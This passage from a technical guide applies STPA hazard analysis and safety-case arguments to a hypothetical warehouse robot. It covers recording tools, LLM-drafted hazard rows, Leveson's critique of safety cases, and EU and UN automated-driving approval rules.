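These queries can find missing links but not wrong ones. LS-3 would pass if an analyst linked it to C-1, the controller's 0.5 s deadline, although the delay in LS-3 comes from the network. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA Procedure* helps prevent wrong links by requiring analysts to explain how an existing controller constraint addresses each scenario they link to it. Writing that explanation for LS-3 would probably expose the mistake.

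### From the table to the hazard log

The loss-scenario table is organised by cause, while a hazard log is organised by hazard. All eight of the robot's scenarios lead to H-1, so they share one entry in the log. That entry might give the hazard, its possible harm, the adopted mitigations, the person responsible and the identifiers of the scenarios that are still open. It doesn't need to repeat the scenario sentences, because people would have to update them in two places.

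The team also needs a rule for setting a hazard's status based on the status of its scenarios. The simplest is that H-1 stays open as long as any of its scenarios is open. If the team or a manager decides to operate the robot with LS-4 unresolved, the log should record who accepted this and any conditions, such as using the robot only in dry aisles.

The log also covers hazards that this STPA did not examine, such as a battery fire that an electrical engineer identified by another method. The team keeps using the log during operation and often records new information there first. If a worker reports that a robot stopped 10 cm from someone, the team should follow the entry for H-1 back to the table and either correct an existing scenario or add a new one.

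### Three tools for keeping the record

Commercial and open tools differ in how much of this record they hold. In the *Loss Scenario Table* of Astah System Safety, a modelling program, the analyst makes a separate table for each UCA. Each row contains a numbered causal factor, a hint word from a list and one or more scenarios. A circle marks each UCA that has a table. This helps analysts find UCAs that nobody has started, but a marked UCA's table may cover only one class. Teams should choose their list of hint words early because, according to Astah, switching lists clears the hint words already entered.

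Each scenario in this layout sits under one factor, so an analyst recording a scenario that combines dust and a wet floor would have to choose one of them or write the scenario twice. Astah describes no columns for solutions, requirements or evidence. A team could add them after exporting the table to Excel, but would then have to keep two copies consistent.

The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, includes an STPA procedure in its Trustable Software Framework. The foundation's *STPA results schema* has 11 linked tables, which analysts store as plain text so they can keep them under version control with the software. Each record has an identifier, and a field can list identifiers from another table, which allows many-to-many links.

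The procedure divides the four scenario classes into 15 types. For each step in a control loop, the analyst has to enter a result for every type, even if it is "not applicable", "out of scope" or "scenario already found". A reviewer can therefore tell a type that the analyst considered and ruled out from one that nobody has looked at. This makes the record longer. A loop with only one command and one item of feedback needs 30 rows, many of which will contain no scenario.

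The procedure's review criteria can be used as queries to find gaps in the table. For example, each UCA must have a constraint, and each applicable scenario must link to a constraint and to a UCA or hazard. Analysts write constraints as statements that a test can prove false. When a test fails, Codethink, a software company that uses the framework, recommends checking both the software and the STPA model, since either could be wrong. The schema has no columns for the owner or for rejected solutions, so a team would need to add these columns or record the information elsewhere.

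The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards organisation, takes a third approach. Its Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) extends SysML, a language for modelling systems, so engineers can link a scenario to the designers' own model of the brakes. OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) Libraries and Profiles* (2021) treats tables and diagrams as two views of one model, so a change in either appears in both. A loss scenario contains causal factors, a flaw in one of four parts of the control loop, and UCAs. A "Recommendation" link connects the scenario to a requirement, and the team's requirements software can then record the owner, due date and tests.

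RAAML allows a scenario to have any number of factors and UCAs, including none. This makes many-to-many links easy to record, but because an empty scenario is also valid, a team still has to run its own queries to find gaps.

The language is still changing. OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026) lists version 1.1, from December 2025, as the current formal version and 1.2, from September 2026, as a beta. According to OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) 1.2 RTF*, version 1.2 renames "ProcessModelFlaw" as "ControlFlaw" because the old name caused confusion. This makes sense because a damaged cable, for example, is a flaw in control but not in a process model.

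Radley (2022), a user at the space company Blue Origin, objected in *STPA is not properly implemented* that RAAML had no safety constraints and no link from losses to hazards. The second objection seems too strong, because OMG's 2021 text defines an association between losses and hazards called "RiskRealization". Teams that use RAAML should still check that their software lets them record both safety constraints and links from losses to hazards.

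### Drafting and linking rows with a language model

A large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from a prompt, can quickly draft hundreds of rows. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, using the aircraft braking example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Their software stores each loss, hazard, UCA and scenario as a Python object with explicit links to the others. They gave the model a picture of the control structure and lists of losses and hazards, then asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged the results.

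| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result for scenarios is much weaker than it looks. The list of hazards included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about these. One described a communication error that stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is unrelated to an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not pertain to the system or its environment, but the judges marked all 22 as correct and useful. Counting them as incorrect lowers the score from 98% to 54%.

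The published scenarios also lack detail. One records only that a structural failure of the wing results in a loss of airframe integrity. It includes a broken part and a hazard but no command, feedback or belief, so an engineer would learn little from it about what to change in the braking system.

The UCAs stayed on topic because each had to name a command in the diagram, but the prompt made linking a scenario to a UCA optional. A team could probably avoid many irrelevant scenarios by giving the model only the hazards of the team's system and requiring a UCA and a class for each scenario.

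Raeisdanaei and colleagues also tested whether the model could link hazards to the right losses. Across 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems, it found every link in the handbook, and their figures imply that it proposed nine more. At least one of the nine was reasonable, since it connected the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with injury to a patient or non-patient. But a model can find every correct link by proposing too many. In the military aviation example, the reported accuracy and precision imply that it linked all 21 pairs. The test did not cover links from scenarios to requirements or from requirements to evidence, which are harder to judge because they depend on the design.

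GPT-4o is now old, and the handbook may have been in its training data. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, used newer models and gave them less freedom. Their software creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and UCA type, and the LLM must fill it with a UCA or a reason why none applies. The software then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as missing links, vague wording and references to unverified standards. If errors remain, it will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

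The checks address mistakes that Tetteh and colleagues describe as familiar: LLMs cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". As with the gap queries, the software can check that every blank is filled but not that the content is right. It stops at UCAs and constraints, so the study doesn't show how well newer models write loss scenarios.

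When a team merges tables from several models or analysts, a person has to decide whether two rows describe the same scenario before giving them a common identifier, because software can miss matches that are worded differently. Tetteh and colleagues first had software compare the models' results by identifier. It reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Counting shared words still missed many matches, and a method that compared meanings found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

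An LLM can also influence which scenarios a team considers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI developers' internal use of their own systems, used one LLM to draft scenarios for each UCA and another to group them. The paper presents the results as candidates rather than a complete list, partly because the LLMs may have skewed the selection.

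A team can treat the output the same way by marking each generated row as a draft until a named engineer has checked it against the design. For the robot, a model could quickly suggest scenarios for the six missing combinations of UCA and class. For UCA-2 and the control path, it might propose that the network delivers an old Override command again after a person has entered the field. This scenario fits the template and sounds plausible, but only someone who knows the network can say whether it discards old messages.

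## Turning the table into a safety-case argument

The loss-scenario table records how the robot could hurt someone and what its engineers have done about it. A safety case also has to give reasons to believe they have done enough. The table already contains part of this argument, because each scenario links up to a hazard and a loss and down to a requirement and a test. An analyst can turn these links into a chain of claims, but has to write the rest of the argument separately.

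### Two notations

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published version 3 of the GSN standard, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. The GSN symbols below follow the description in Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*.

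| Purpose | GSN element | CAE element | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to support | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | Dusty air does not delay the Stop command beyond 0.5 s |
| How smaller claims support a larger one | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Consider each known cause of a late Stop command |
| Direct support for a claim | Solution (circle) | Evidence | The results of 200 dust tests |
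| Scope, or the meaning of a term | Context (rounded rectangle) | Usually part of a claim | A "shared aisle" is any aisle open to people on foot |
| A premise without support | Assumption (ellipse) | Usually part of an argument | People stand still |
| A reason for a choice | Justification (ellipse) | Usually part of an argument | Dust tests use dust swept from the warehouse floor |

A "solution" in GSN is a piece of evidence, but in STPA it is a proposed change to the system. A diamond in GSN marks a claim that is not yet developed. Solid-headed arrows show support, and hollow-headed arrows attach context.

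Graydon points out in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that the definitions of the context element allow several readings, so people may place too much confidence in an argument. Suppose the robot's top claim has the context "shared aisles with level floors". One reader may take this as a limit on the claim, and another as a statement that the warehouse has no ramps. If the warehouse does have a ramp, the first reader knows that the argument does not cover it, but the second may let the robot drive down it.

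### From losses to evidence

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives a general CAE pattern that an analyst can fill in from the results of an STPA:

1. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context.
2. An argument breaks this down into the losses that stakeholders will not accept.
3. A claim for each loss states that it will not happen.
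4. An argument breaks each loss down into the hazards that contribute to it.
5. A claim for each hazard states that it will not occur, because particular control actions prevent it.
6. An argument identifies the ways in which each control action could be unsafe. These are the UCAs.
7. A further argument covers the loss scenarios that contribute to each UCA.
8. Evidence shows that mitigations are in place or that the system meets its safety requirements.

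The arguments that break a claim into parts work only if the list of parts is complete. If the team left out a hazard at step 4, the claim about the loss would not follow, even with perfect evidence for every other hazard.

An analyst has to adjust the pattern in two places. Step 6 identifies dangers, such as "the controller could give Stop too late". To support a claim that the robot is safe, the analyst has to replace this with a claim that the controller does not give Stop too late, or that no harm follows if it does.

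The other adjustment is to step 7, which covers only scenarios that contribute to a UCA. Following the pattern literally would leave out LS-3 (the network delay) and LS-4 (the wet floor), because UCA-1 occurs in neither. The remedy is to add, beside the UCAs, a claim that a correct command takes proper effect.

The pattern's main practical benefit is traceability. Mylius notes that if an incident shows that an assumption was wrong, the team can follow the links to the parts of the safety case that it needs to revise. He also suggests that the pattern can build confidence that no causal factors are missing from the safety case. That holds only for factors already in the STPA, because a scenario that nobody thought of will be missing from both.

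### Generating the argument by software

Mylius draws on earlier work at the German Aerospace Center. *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024) describes storing the design, the STPA and the safety case in one model, so a script can generate a GSN argument from the links in that model. The argument has six levels: losses, hazards, control actions, UCAs, loss scenarios and mitigations. If one mitigation addresses several scenarios, the script creates it once and links it to each of them.

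Every level also has assumptions, each of which needs a justification. One assumption at the control-action level is that the team has identified all the UCAs, and justifying it requires a peer review. The software flags assumptions with no justification, justifications that nobody has carried out, and UCAs with no scenarios.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues demonstrate this on a simplified system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. In one scenario, the pilot misunderstands how the system works and so selects the wrong mode. The mitigation is to show the pilot which mode is active. The software marks this goal as undeveloped, since nobody has yet shown that the display exists and works. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that generating an argument does not make it correct or sufficient, and that automation may create false confidence.

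Their pattern extends the one by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, who use a train door controller as their example. The hazard is that the door closes on a person in the doorway, and the UCA is that the controller does not give the Open command when someone is there. One causal factor is a process model that leaves out the need to open the door in this situation. The resulting requirement is that the controller must give the Open command when it detects a person in the doorway and a partially open door. The branch ends at an undeveloped goal, the claim that engineers have correctly implemented and verified this requirement.

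The UCA applies whenever a person is in the doorway, but the requirement covers only a partially open door. If the door closed on someone's sleeve and the position sensor registered the door as fully closed, the controller could keep it shut and still meet the requirement. There may be a good reason for the narrower wording, such as a second sensor in the door's edge. Someone has to add that reason to the argument, because software that converts table rows into argument boxes cannot supply it.

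Denney and Pai, in *A Lightweight Methodology for Safety Case Assembly*, start from ordinary tables instead of a model. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on the Swift, an experimental unmanned aircraft whose engineers already kept tables of hazards and requirements. Their rules turn a hazard into the goal "[hazard] is mitigated", a cause into the goal "[cause] is managed", and a mitigation into an argument strategy. A requirement becomes the goal "[requirement] holds", and the document recording its verification becomes evidence.

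One branch concerns an overheating motor. The cause is insufficient airflow, the mitigation is monitoring, the requirement is that the autopilot can monitor the temperatures of the engine and motor controller, and the evidence is the pre-flight checklist. The branch has an entry at every level, but it needs further claims about what happens after the monitor detects the heat, because monitoring does not cool a motor and a checklist shows at most that someone checks the monitor before take-off.

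Denney and Pai guard against this with rules that mark almost every new element as undeveloped, to show that nobody has yet judged whether it is complete and sufficient. They also leave a blank goal just above the evidence, where an engineer has to write what the checklist is meant to show.

Writing the argument can also improve the hazard record by adding to the tables. For a wrongly programmed motor controller, the tables listed only one strategy, a checklist. An engineer working on the argument could add two more, checking the software's parameter values before flight and checking them again while the software runs. These would become new rows in the tables.

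Many projects use several methods of hazard analysis. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) propose a single pattern for fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA. They observe that safety arguments tend to be too abstract, with an evidence box that cites a large package of documents. For the robot, a box labelled "test reports" would have this problem, because a reader could not tell which of several hundred tests involved dust.

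### The robot's branch, from top claim to test

The table below follows one branch of the robot's argument down to the dust tests.

| Claim | Support | Why the support should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **CL-1:** The robot is acceptably safe to use in shared aisles | CL-2 | Injury is the only loss in the analysis |
| **CL-2:** The robot does not injure anyone [L-1] | CL-3, and a claim for each other hazard in the hazard log, such as a battery fire | The log lists every known hazard that could injure someone |
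| **CL-3:** The moving robot is never closer to a person than its stopping distance [H-1] | CL-4, and a claim about the Override command [UCA-2] | Stop and Override are the two commands that the team linked to H-1 |
| **CL-4:** The Stop command prevents H-1 | CL-5, a claim that the controller does not release Stop too soon [UCA-3], and a claim that a timely Stop command takes proper effect [LS-3, LS-4] | A command works if the controller gives it correctly and the robot responds |
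| **CL-5:** The controller does not give Stop too late [UCA-1] | CL-6, and claims for LS-2, LS-5 and LS-6 | These are the four known scenarios in which UCA-1 occurs |
| **CL-6:** Dusty air does not delay Stop beyond 0.5 s [LS-1] | CL-7 | The usual reaction time is 0.3 s, so the total is at most 0.4 s |
| **CL-7:** The dust filter adds no more than 0.1 s [RS-1] | EV-1: in 200 dust tests, the longest reaction time was 0.38 s | The tests used the same filter and software as the robot in service |

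The first two columns come mostly from the table of scenarios. Someone has to write the third, and a reviewer will find most of the weak points there.

The team's table links the speed limit, RS-2, to LS-1, but RS-2 does not appear in this branch because driving more slowly does not change when the controller gives the Stop command. RS-2 supports the neighbouring claim that a timely Stop command takes proper effect, because it shortens the distance the robot needs to stop. The table shows that RS-2 helps with LS-1 but not how.

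CL-4 also reveals a gap. Besides giving Stop too late or releasing it too soon, the controller could fail to give it at all. The team noted this last possibility when it went through the four types of UCA but never gave it an identifier.

**UCA-4:** The safety controller gives no Stop command when a person is in the protective field and the robot is moving [H-1].

The team's earlier query for missing scenarios could not find this because it searched only the UCAs with identifiers. Adding UCA-4 raises the number of empty combinations of UCA and class from six to ten. A scenario in which an overhanging load hides a person until the collision would fill one of them.

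### Completeness and sufficiency

The phrase "the four known scenarios" in CL-5 needs support, because a fifth could exist. The published methods mostly treat completeness as an assumption. Denney and Pai's generated arguments include the assumption "Hazards have been completely and correctly identified to the extent possible." Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that analysts commonly miss scenarios, causal factors and requirements in the last step of STPA.

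A team can give better reasons than a bare assumption. For the robot, it could record that it considered all four scenario classes for every UCA, that it asked about failure and non-failure causes each time, and that the people who maintain the scanner took part. It could also have two analysts work separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 causes and the other 18, with 12 in common. Between them they have found 26. A standard method for estimating the size of a wildlife population gives a total of

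20 × 18 / 12 = 30

which suggests that about four causes are still missing. The method assumes that every cause is equally easy to find and that neither analyst influences the other. In practice, both analysts are likely to miss the same obscure causes, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is most useful when it is bad, because it then shows that the search has to continue.

Even a complete list of scenarios does not show that each mitigation works well enough. The dust tests, for example, produced no late commands in 200 attempts. If the true chance of a reaction time over 0.4 s in dust were 1.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200 tests. To rule out a chance of 0.1% with the same confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a late command, and the test dust would have to resemble the dust in the warehouse.

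The robot also has a safety margin, which may be a better reason for confidence than more tests. At 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, it can stop before hitting someone standing still if the brakes receive the command within 0.96 s, so a reaction time of 0.45 s would violate RS-1 but not cause a collision. The team should include this calculation in the argument because the table records only that the robot met the requirement.

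Some researchers have proposed calculating a single number for confidence in the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support them with an example that produces a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. A percentage beside CL-1 would probably convey more certainty than the team has.

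### Assumptions and residual risk

GSN defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". This suits minor premises, but a large part of an argument can depend on one. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, for example, include the assumption that identifying and elaborating scenarios and causal factors mitigates the UCA. Identifying a scenario does not change the train door, so the argument depends on the requirements further down, and the assumption should include that dependence.

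The robot's assumption A-1, that people stand still, is worse because it is false, and the 2.0 m field is too short if someone walks towards the robot at 1.0 m/s in dusty air. Lowering the robot's speed limit from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s would be just enough on a dry floor, even if the network took the full 0.2 s that RS-3 allows. The robot and the person would then need 1.95 m between them:

1.0 × 0.6 + 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) + 1.0 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.60 + 0.25 + 1.10 = 1.95 m

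The first two terms add up to the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks before the robot stops. The team therefore has to lower the speed limit, extend the field, or keep people from walking towards a moving robot. Leaving A-1 in an ellipse at the side of the diagram would hide this design problem.

In the software of Ahlbrecht and colleagues, an assumption can be marked "justified" before anyone has carried out the planned check, because the status means that the check would be good enough. Their example has 12 justified assumptions but only eight completed checks, so a reader who looked only at the first number would overestimate the progress.

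Some risk remains even after a team has closed every scenario. A closed row shows that the team accepted the mitigation but not how much risk is left, and small risks add up. Suppose each of the robot's eight scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance per robot per year of injuring someone after mitigation. Each risk would look negligible alone, but a fleet of 50 robots would injure someone about once every 25 years. The real chances are unknown, and some may be impossible to estimate, so the safety case should at least list the remaining risks and name the person who accepted them.

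Denney, Pai and colleagues deal with this by adding a separate risk model. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2022) combines a structured argument with barrier models, which show the safeguards between a hazard and its harm. These models help engineers match safety measures to the size of the risk. In their later tool, described in *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach*, the argument gives a qualitative justification and the model of safeguards gives a quantitative basis for assessing risk.

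This can work well for safeguards with known failure rates and little in common. It is harder to apply to the robot, since dust could both blind the scanner and make the floor slippery. A model that treated the scanner and the brakes as independent barriers would then underestimate the risk.

### Unresolved scenarios as defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. An open loss scenario is a defeater because it describes a specific way a claim could be false. LS-4 casts doubt on the claim that a timely Stop command takes proper effect. It also casts doubt on CL-4, CL-3, CL-2 and CL-1, since each depends on the claim below it.

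Other defeaters apply to the reasoning or the evidence. People walk, and this is a defeater for the inference from stopping distance to safety, even if the robot meets every requirement. If engineers had changed the filter after the dust tests, that would be a defeater for EV-1, although CL-7 might still be true.

The team can generate the first kind automatically by finding every open row and attaching it to the claim it threatens.

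| Defeater | Claim in doubt | What could remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| LS-2, overhanging load | CL-5 | A frame at the loading station that blocks oversized loads |
| LS-3, network delay | A timely Stop takes proper effect | A test with the network under its heaviest expected traffic |
| LS-4, wet floor | A timely Stop takes proper effect | The stopping test that nobody has run yet |
| LS-5 and LS-6, wrong labels | CL-5 | Stopping for every object instead of only for people |
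| LS-7, delayed video | The Override command does not lead to H-1 | Removing the Override command |
| LS-8, locked wheels | The controller does not release Stop too soon | Holding Stop for at least 2 s, with a test on a wet floor |
| UCA-4, with no scenarios yet | CL-4 | Completing the analysis |

Only LS-1 is closed, so the team cannot yet support CL-1, but the defeaters show which narrower claim it could support soonest. For a trial, the company could switch off the trained detector so that the robot stops for every object, disable the Override command, and have someone check that the floor is dry before each shift and after every spill. LS-4 to LS-8 would then no longer apply. The team would still have to fit the loading frame, test the network, analyse UCA-4 and reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s.

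The drawback of the narrower claim is that the robot would stop for cartons again. The limits also need enforcement, since a written condition that floors be dry doesn't keep the robot off a wet floor if a pipe leaks halfway through a shift.

A team should keep the record of a defeater after resolving it, as it does for rejected solutions. If a safety case has no recorded defeaters, it may be because nobody looked for any.

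### Leveson's objection

Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "assurance case" as the general term and keeps "safety case" for an argument that the system is safe. Her objection is largely that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports the conclusion and overlooking evidence against it.

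Leveson also objects to the timing of assurance work. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she describes a 2020 paper on GSN that criticises the effort people put into assuring a system after designing it. She says more generally, in her slides in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that safety work starts too late and concentrates on compliance instead of building safety in.

The Nimrod aircraft is the main example. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the accident report by Charles Haddon-Cave, who called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors" and said it had "missed the key dangers". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

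Reviewers may have the same bias. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case leads a regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Another contributor, who had written a paper against safety-case regulation in the United States, added that this kind of regulation demands impractical levels of expertise from regulators, and preferred prescriptive rules based on past accidents.

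*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

### The replies

Supporters of safety cases accept some of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Ewen Denney similarly says in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) that a safety case should be an active document that engineers update as they learn more about their hazards and mitigations. He also concedes that safety cases have traditionally been static, which partly supports Leveson's complaint as a description of practice.

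Another reply is that confirmation bias affects every kind of regulation. In the 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it does not badly affect the people who assess civil aircraft. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. The contributor saw no difference in how assessors approached the two presentations. Both people are experienced, but an assessor's bias would be hard for others to notice, particularly colleagues who share it.

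A safety case can also help a team keep track of its work. In the *NYTimes* thread, a rail engineer described a three-year project with 50 people. People came and went, and the safety case helped the team check that it had covered everything and explain this to the rail authority. The engineer agreed with the criticism about confirmation bias but thought the problem was common to all regulatory frameworks.

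In his review of Leveson's 2011 paper, Wilkinson objected to a claim about accident rates that he said she had not substantiated and that published North Sea data did not support. He thought the paper gave useful reminders of the limitations of safety cases but did not show that safety cases don't work. Supporters also lack evidence. According to Habli and colleagues, nobody has established whether most safety activities, including safety cases, are effective and worth their cost.

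### Does starting from the hazard analysis answer her?

Deriving the argument from an early STPA largely answers the objection about timing, if the analysis changed the design. For the robot, LS-1 led to a shorter filter and LS-4 to a lower speed, and the team's record shows that each scenario came before its requirement. If a company had bought 50 robots first and written the scenarios afterwards, the finished argument could look identical, so a reader would need the dates and the rejected proposals to tell whether the analysis had shaped the design.

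Confirmation bias is harder to remove. In STPA, analysts ask how the robot could hurt someone, but in the safety case each answer becomes a reassuring claim. "Dust delays the Stop command" becomes "Dusty air does not delay Stop beyond 0.5 s", and people then have a reason to protect the claim. They can still choose an easy test, word a scenario so narrowly that a small change closes it, or assume that people stand still. The robot's team assumed that people stand still, and its 200 successful tests would not have revealed the problem.

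Recording defeaters gives people a legitimate way to keep asking the original question. It works best if someone who did not write the argument is responsible for finding defeaters and can keep a claim open. People who find and resolve all the defeaters in their own argument may choose the ones they already know how to answer.

Leveson also objects to using hazard analysis to prove a system safe, and no procedure can remove this objection. According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she told people who do this, in a slide, that "you are using it wrong and your goal is futile". An STPA can show that a problem exists, but finding no more problems does not prove that there are none. The top claim therefore cannot rest on the list of scenarios alone, though the team can still make the more modest claim that it has dealt with every scenario it found, under stated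 conditions, and has described how thoroughly it searched. Someone must then decide whether that is enough to deploy the robot, and sign for the decision.

Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. A contributor to the *NYTimes* thread asked whether an explicit argument helps or hinders reviewers in finding weaknesses, and how far they can be primed to believe that a system is safe. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same robot record with ten planted gaps, such as the missing UCA-4, and give only one group the finished argument. If the group with the argument found fewer gaps, that would directly support Leveson's concern about reviewers.

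## What standards and regulators ask of the hazard record

In many countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before selling a driverless vehicle. Type approval certifies that the vehicle model meets the rules, and the authority that grants it can ask to see the hazard analysis. European Union law names STPA as one method a manufacturer may use for that analysis.

### What the European Union inspects

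The main EU text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or when parking. The manufacturer must supply an analysis of how the automated driving system will avoid or mitigate hazards. The approval authority checks for reasoning both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. The manufacturer may base the analysis on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and STPA, or on "any similar process".

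STPA starts from hazards, so using it alone might not satisfy an authority that also wants reasoning from the design. FMEA would supply that reasoning because it starts from the components.

The regulation also lists eight subjects that the analysis must cover. The regulation does not apply to warehouse robots, but the list is a good test of the hypothetical robot's hazard record.

| Subject, shortened from the regulation | Robot's scenarios | Example of what is missing |
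|---|---|---|
| Interactions with other vehicle systems, such as brakes | LS-3, LS-8 | The navigation software drives the motors while the brakes are on |
| Failures and the system's response to them | None | The safety controller's processor crashes |
| Disturbances within the ODD | LS-1, LS-2, LS-4, LS-5 | A person walks towards the robot |
| How the team selected test scenarios and tools | None | A reason for testing on wet floors but not on ramps |
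| Decision-making | LS-1 | The navigation software chooses a route through a crowded aisle |
| Misuse, mistakes and tampering | LS-7 | Workers cover the scanner to avoid false stops |
| Cybersecurity | None | Someone sends a forged Override command |
| Operational problems, such as lost connections or poor maintenance | LS-7 | The brake pads wear out |

The lack of failure scenarios is the most embarrassing gap. The robot's analyst thought of a crashed processor and worn brake pads but added no rows for them, so an assessor would find no sign that anyone had considered them.

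The authority assesses the safety concept through spot checks, checking whether the argument is understandable and logical and whether engineers have implemented it in the system. It then requests tests on points raised in the assessment, simulates faults in individual units, and compares the results with the manufacturer's summary of the hazard analysis. An assessor of the robot might trace LS-1 to the dust tests, then disconnect the scanner and watch what the robot does. Spot checks can reveal that a documented mitigation was never implemented, but they are unlikely to find a scenario missing from the hazard record.

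In the regulation, a "scenario" is a sequence or combination of situations used to assess the driving system, such as low sun glaring into the cameras. Loss scenario LS-6 includes the same physical condition, but also describes how the glare leads to a wrong label, a false belief and a late Stop command. An assessor who asks for scenarios may want only the test conditions, so a team could keep these in a separate table linked to the loss scenarios.

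The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis confidential, but the authority can inspect it during approval and afterwards. The manufacturer must retain it for 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends. The modelling tool used to create the analysis may no longer run by then, so exporting a plain-text copy at each release would be an easy precaution.

The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026. Since 2022, makers of driverless vehicles had been able to use a scheme that exempted them from some approval rules, provided that no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type were registered in the EU each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited numbers, starting with automated valet parking. It sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h and requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer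 also needs an operating manual that names the people responsible for safe operation. The amendment leaves the clause on STPA unchanged.

### When the United Nations rules take effect

On 24 June 2026, countries at the United Nations (UN) vehicle-regulation forum in Geneva voted for global rules on automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that they approved identical requirements under two international agreements. The requirements have a different legal effect under each agreement.

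Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals. The regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends. CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block it. More than half of the parties voted in June, and all those who voted were in favour, so the regulation will probably apply from the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had estimated a much earlier date, about one month after the vote.

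The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the older agreement. Its version of the rules is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The regulation binds a country only once that country writes it into domestic law. A country that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

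Both versions require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, describes it as documented claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or designated assessor reviews the case, and regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Neither this summary nor NHTSA's notice mentions STPA or any other hazard analysis method.

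The quality of the record matters more under these rules than it would under a fixed set of tests, because a manufacturer cannot make up for a weak safety argument by passing a standard braking test. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

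Assessors will also need to agree on what counts as enough evidence. The drafting group has been writing guidance for this purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the group expected to restructure before a meeting in September 2026. The amount of safety-case documentation was still under discussion in February, so a team preparing for approval should not organize its record around one draft's headings.

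### Britain and the United States

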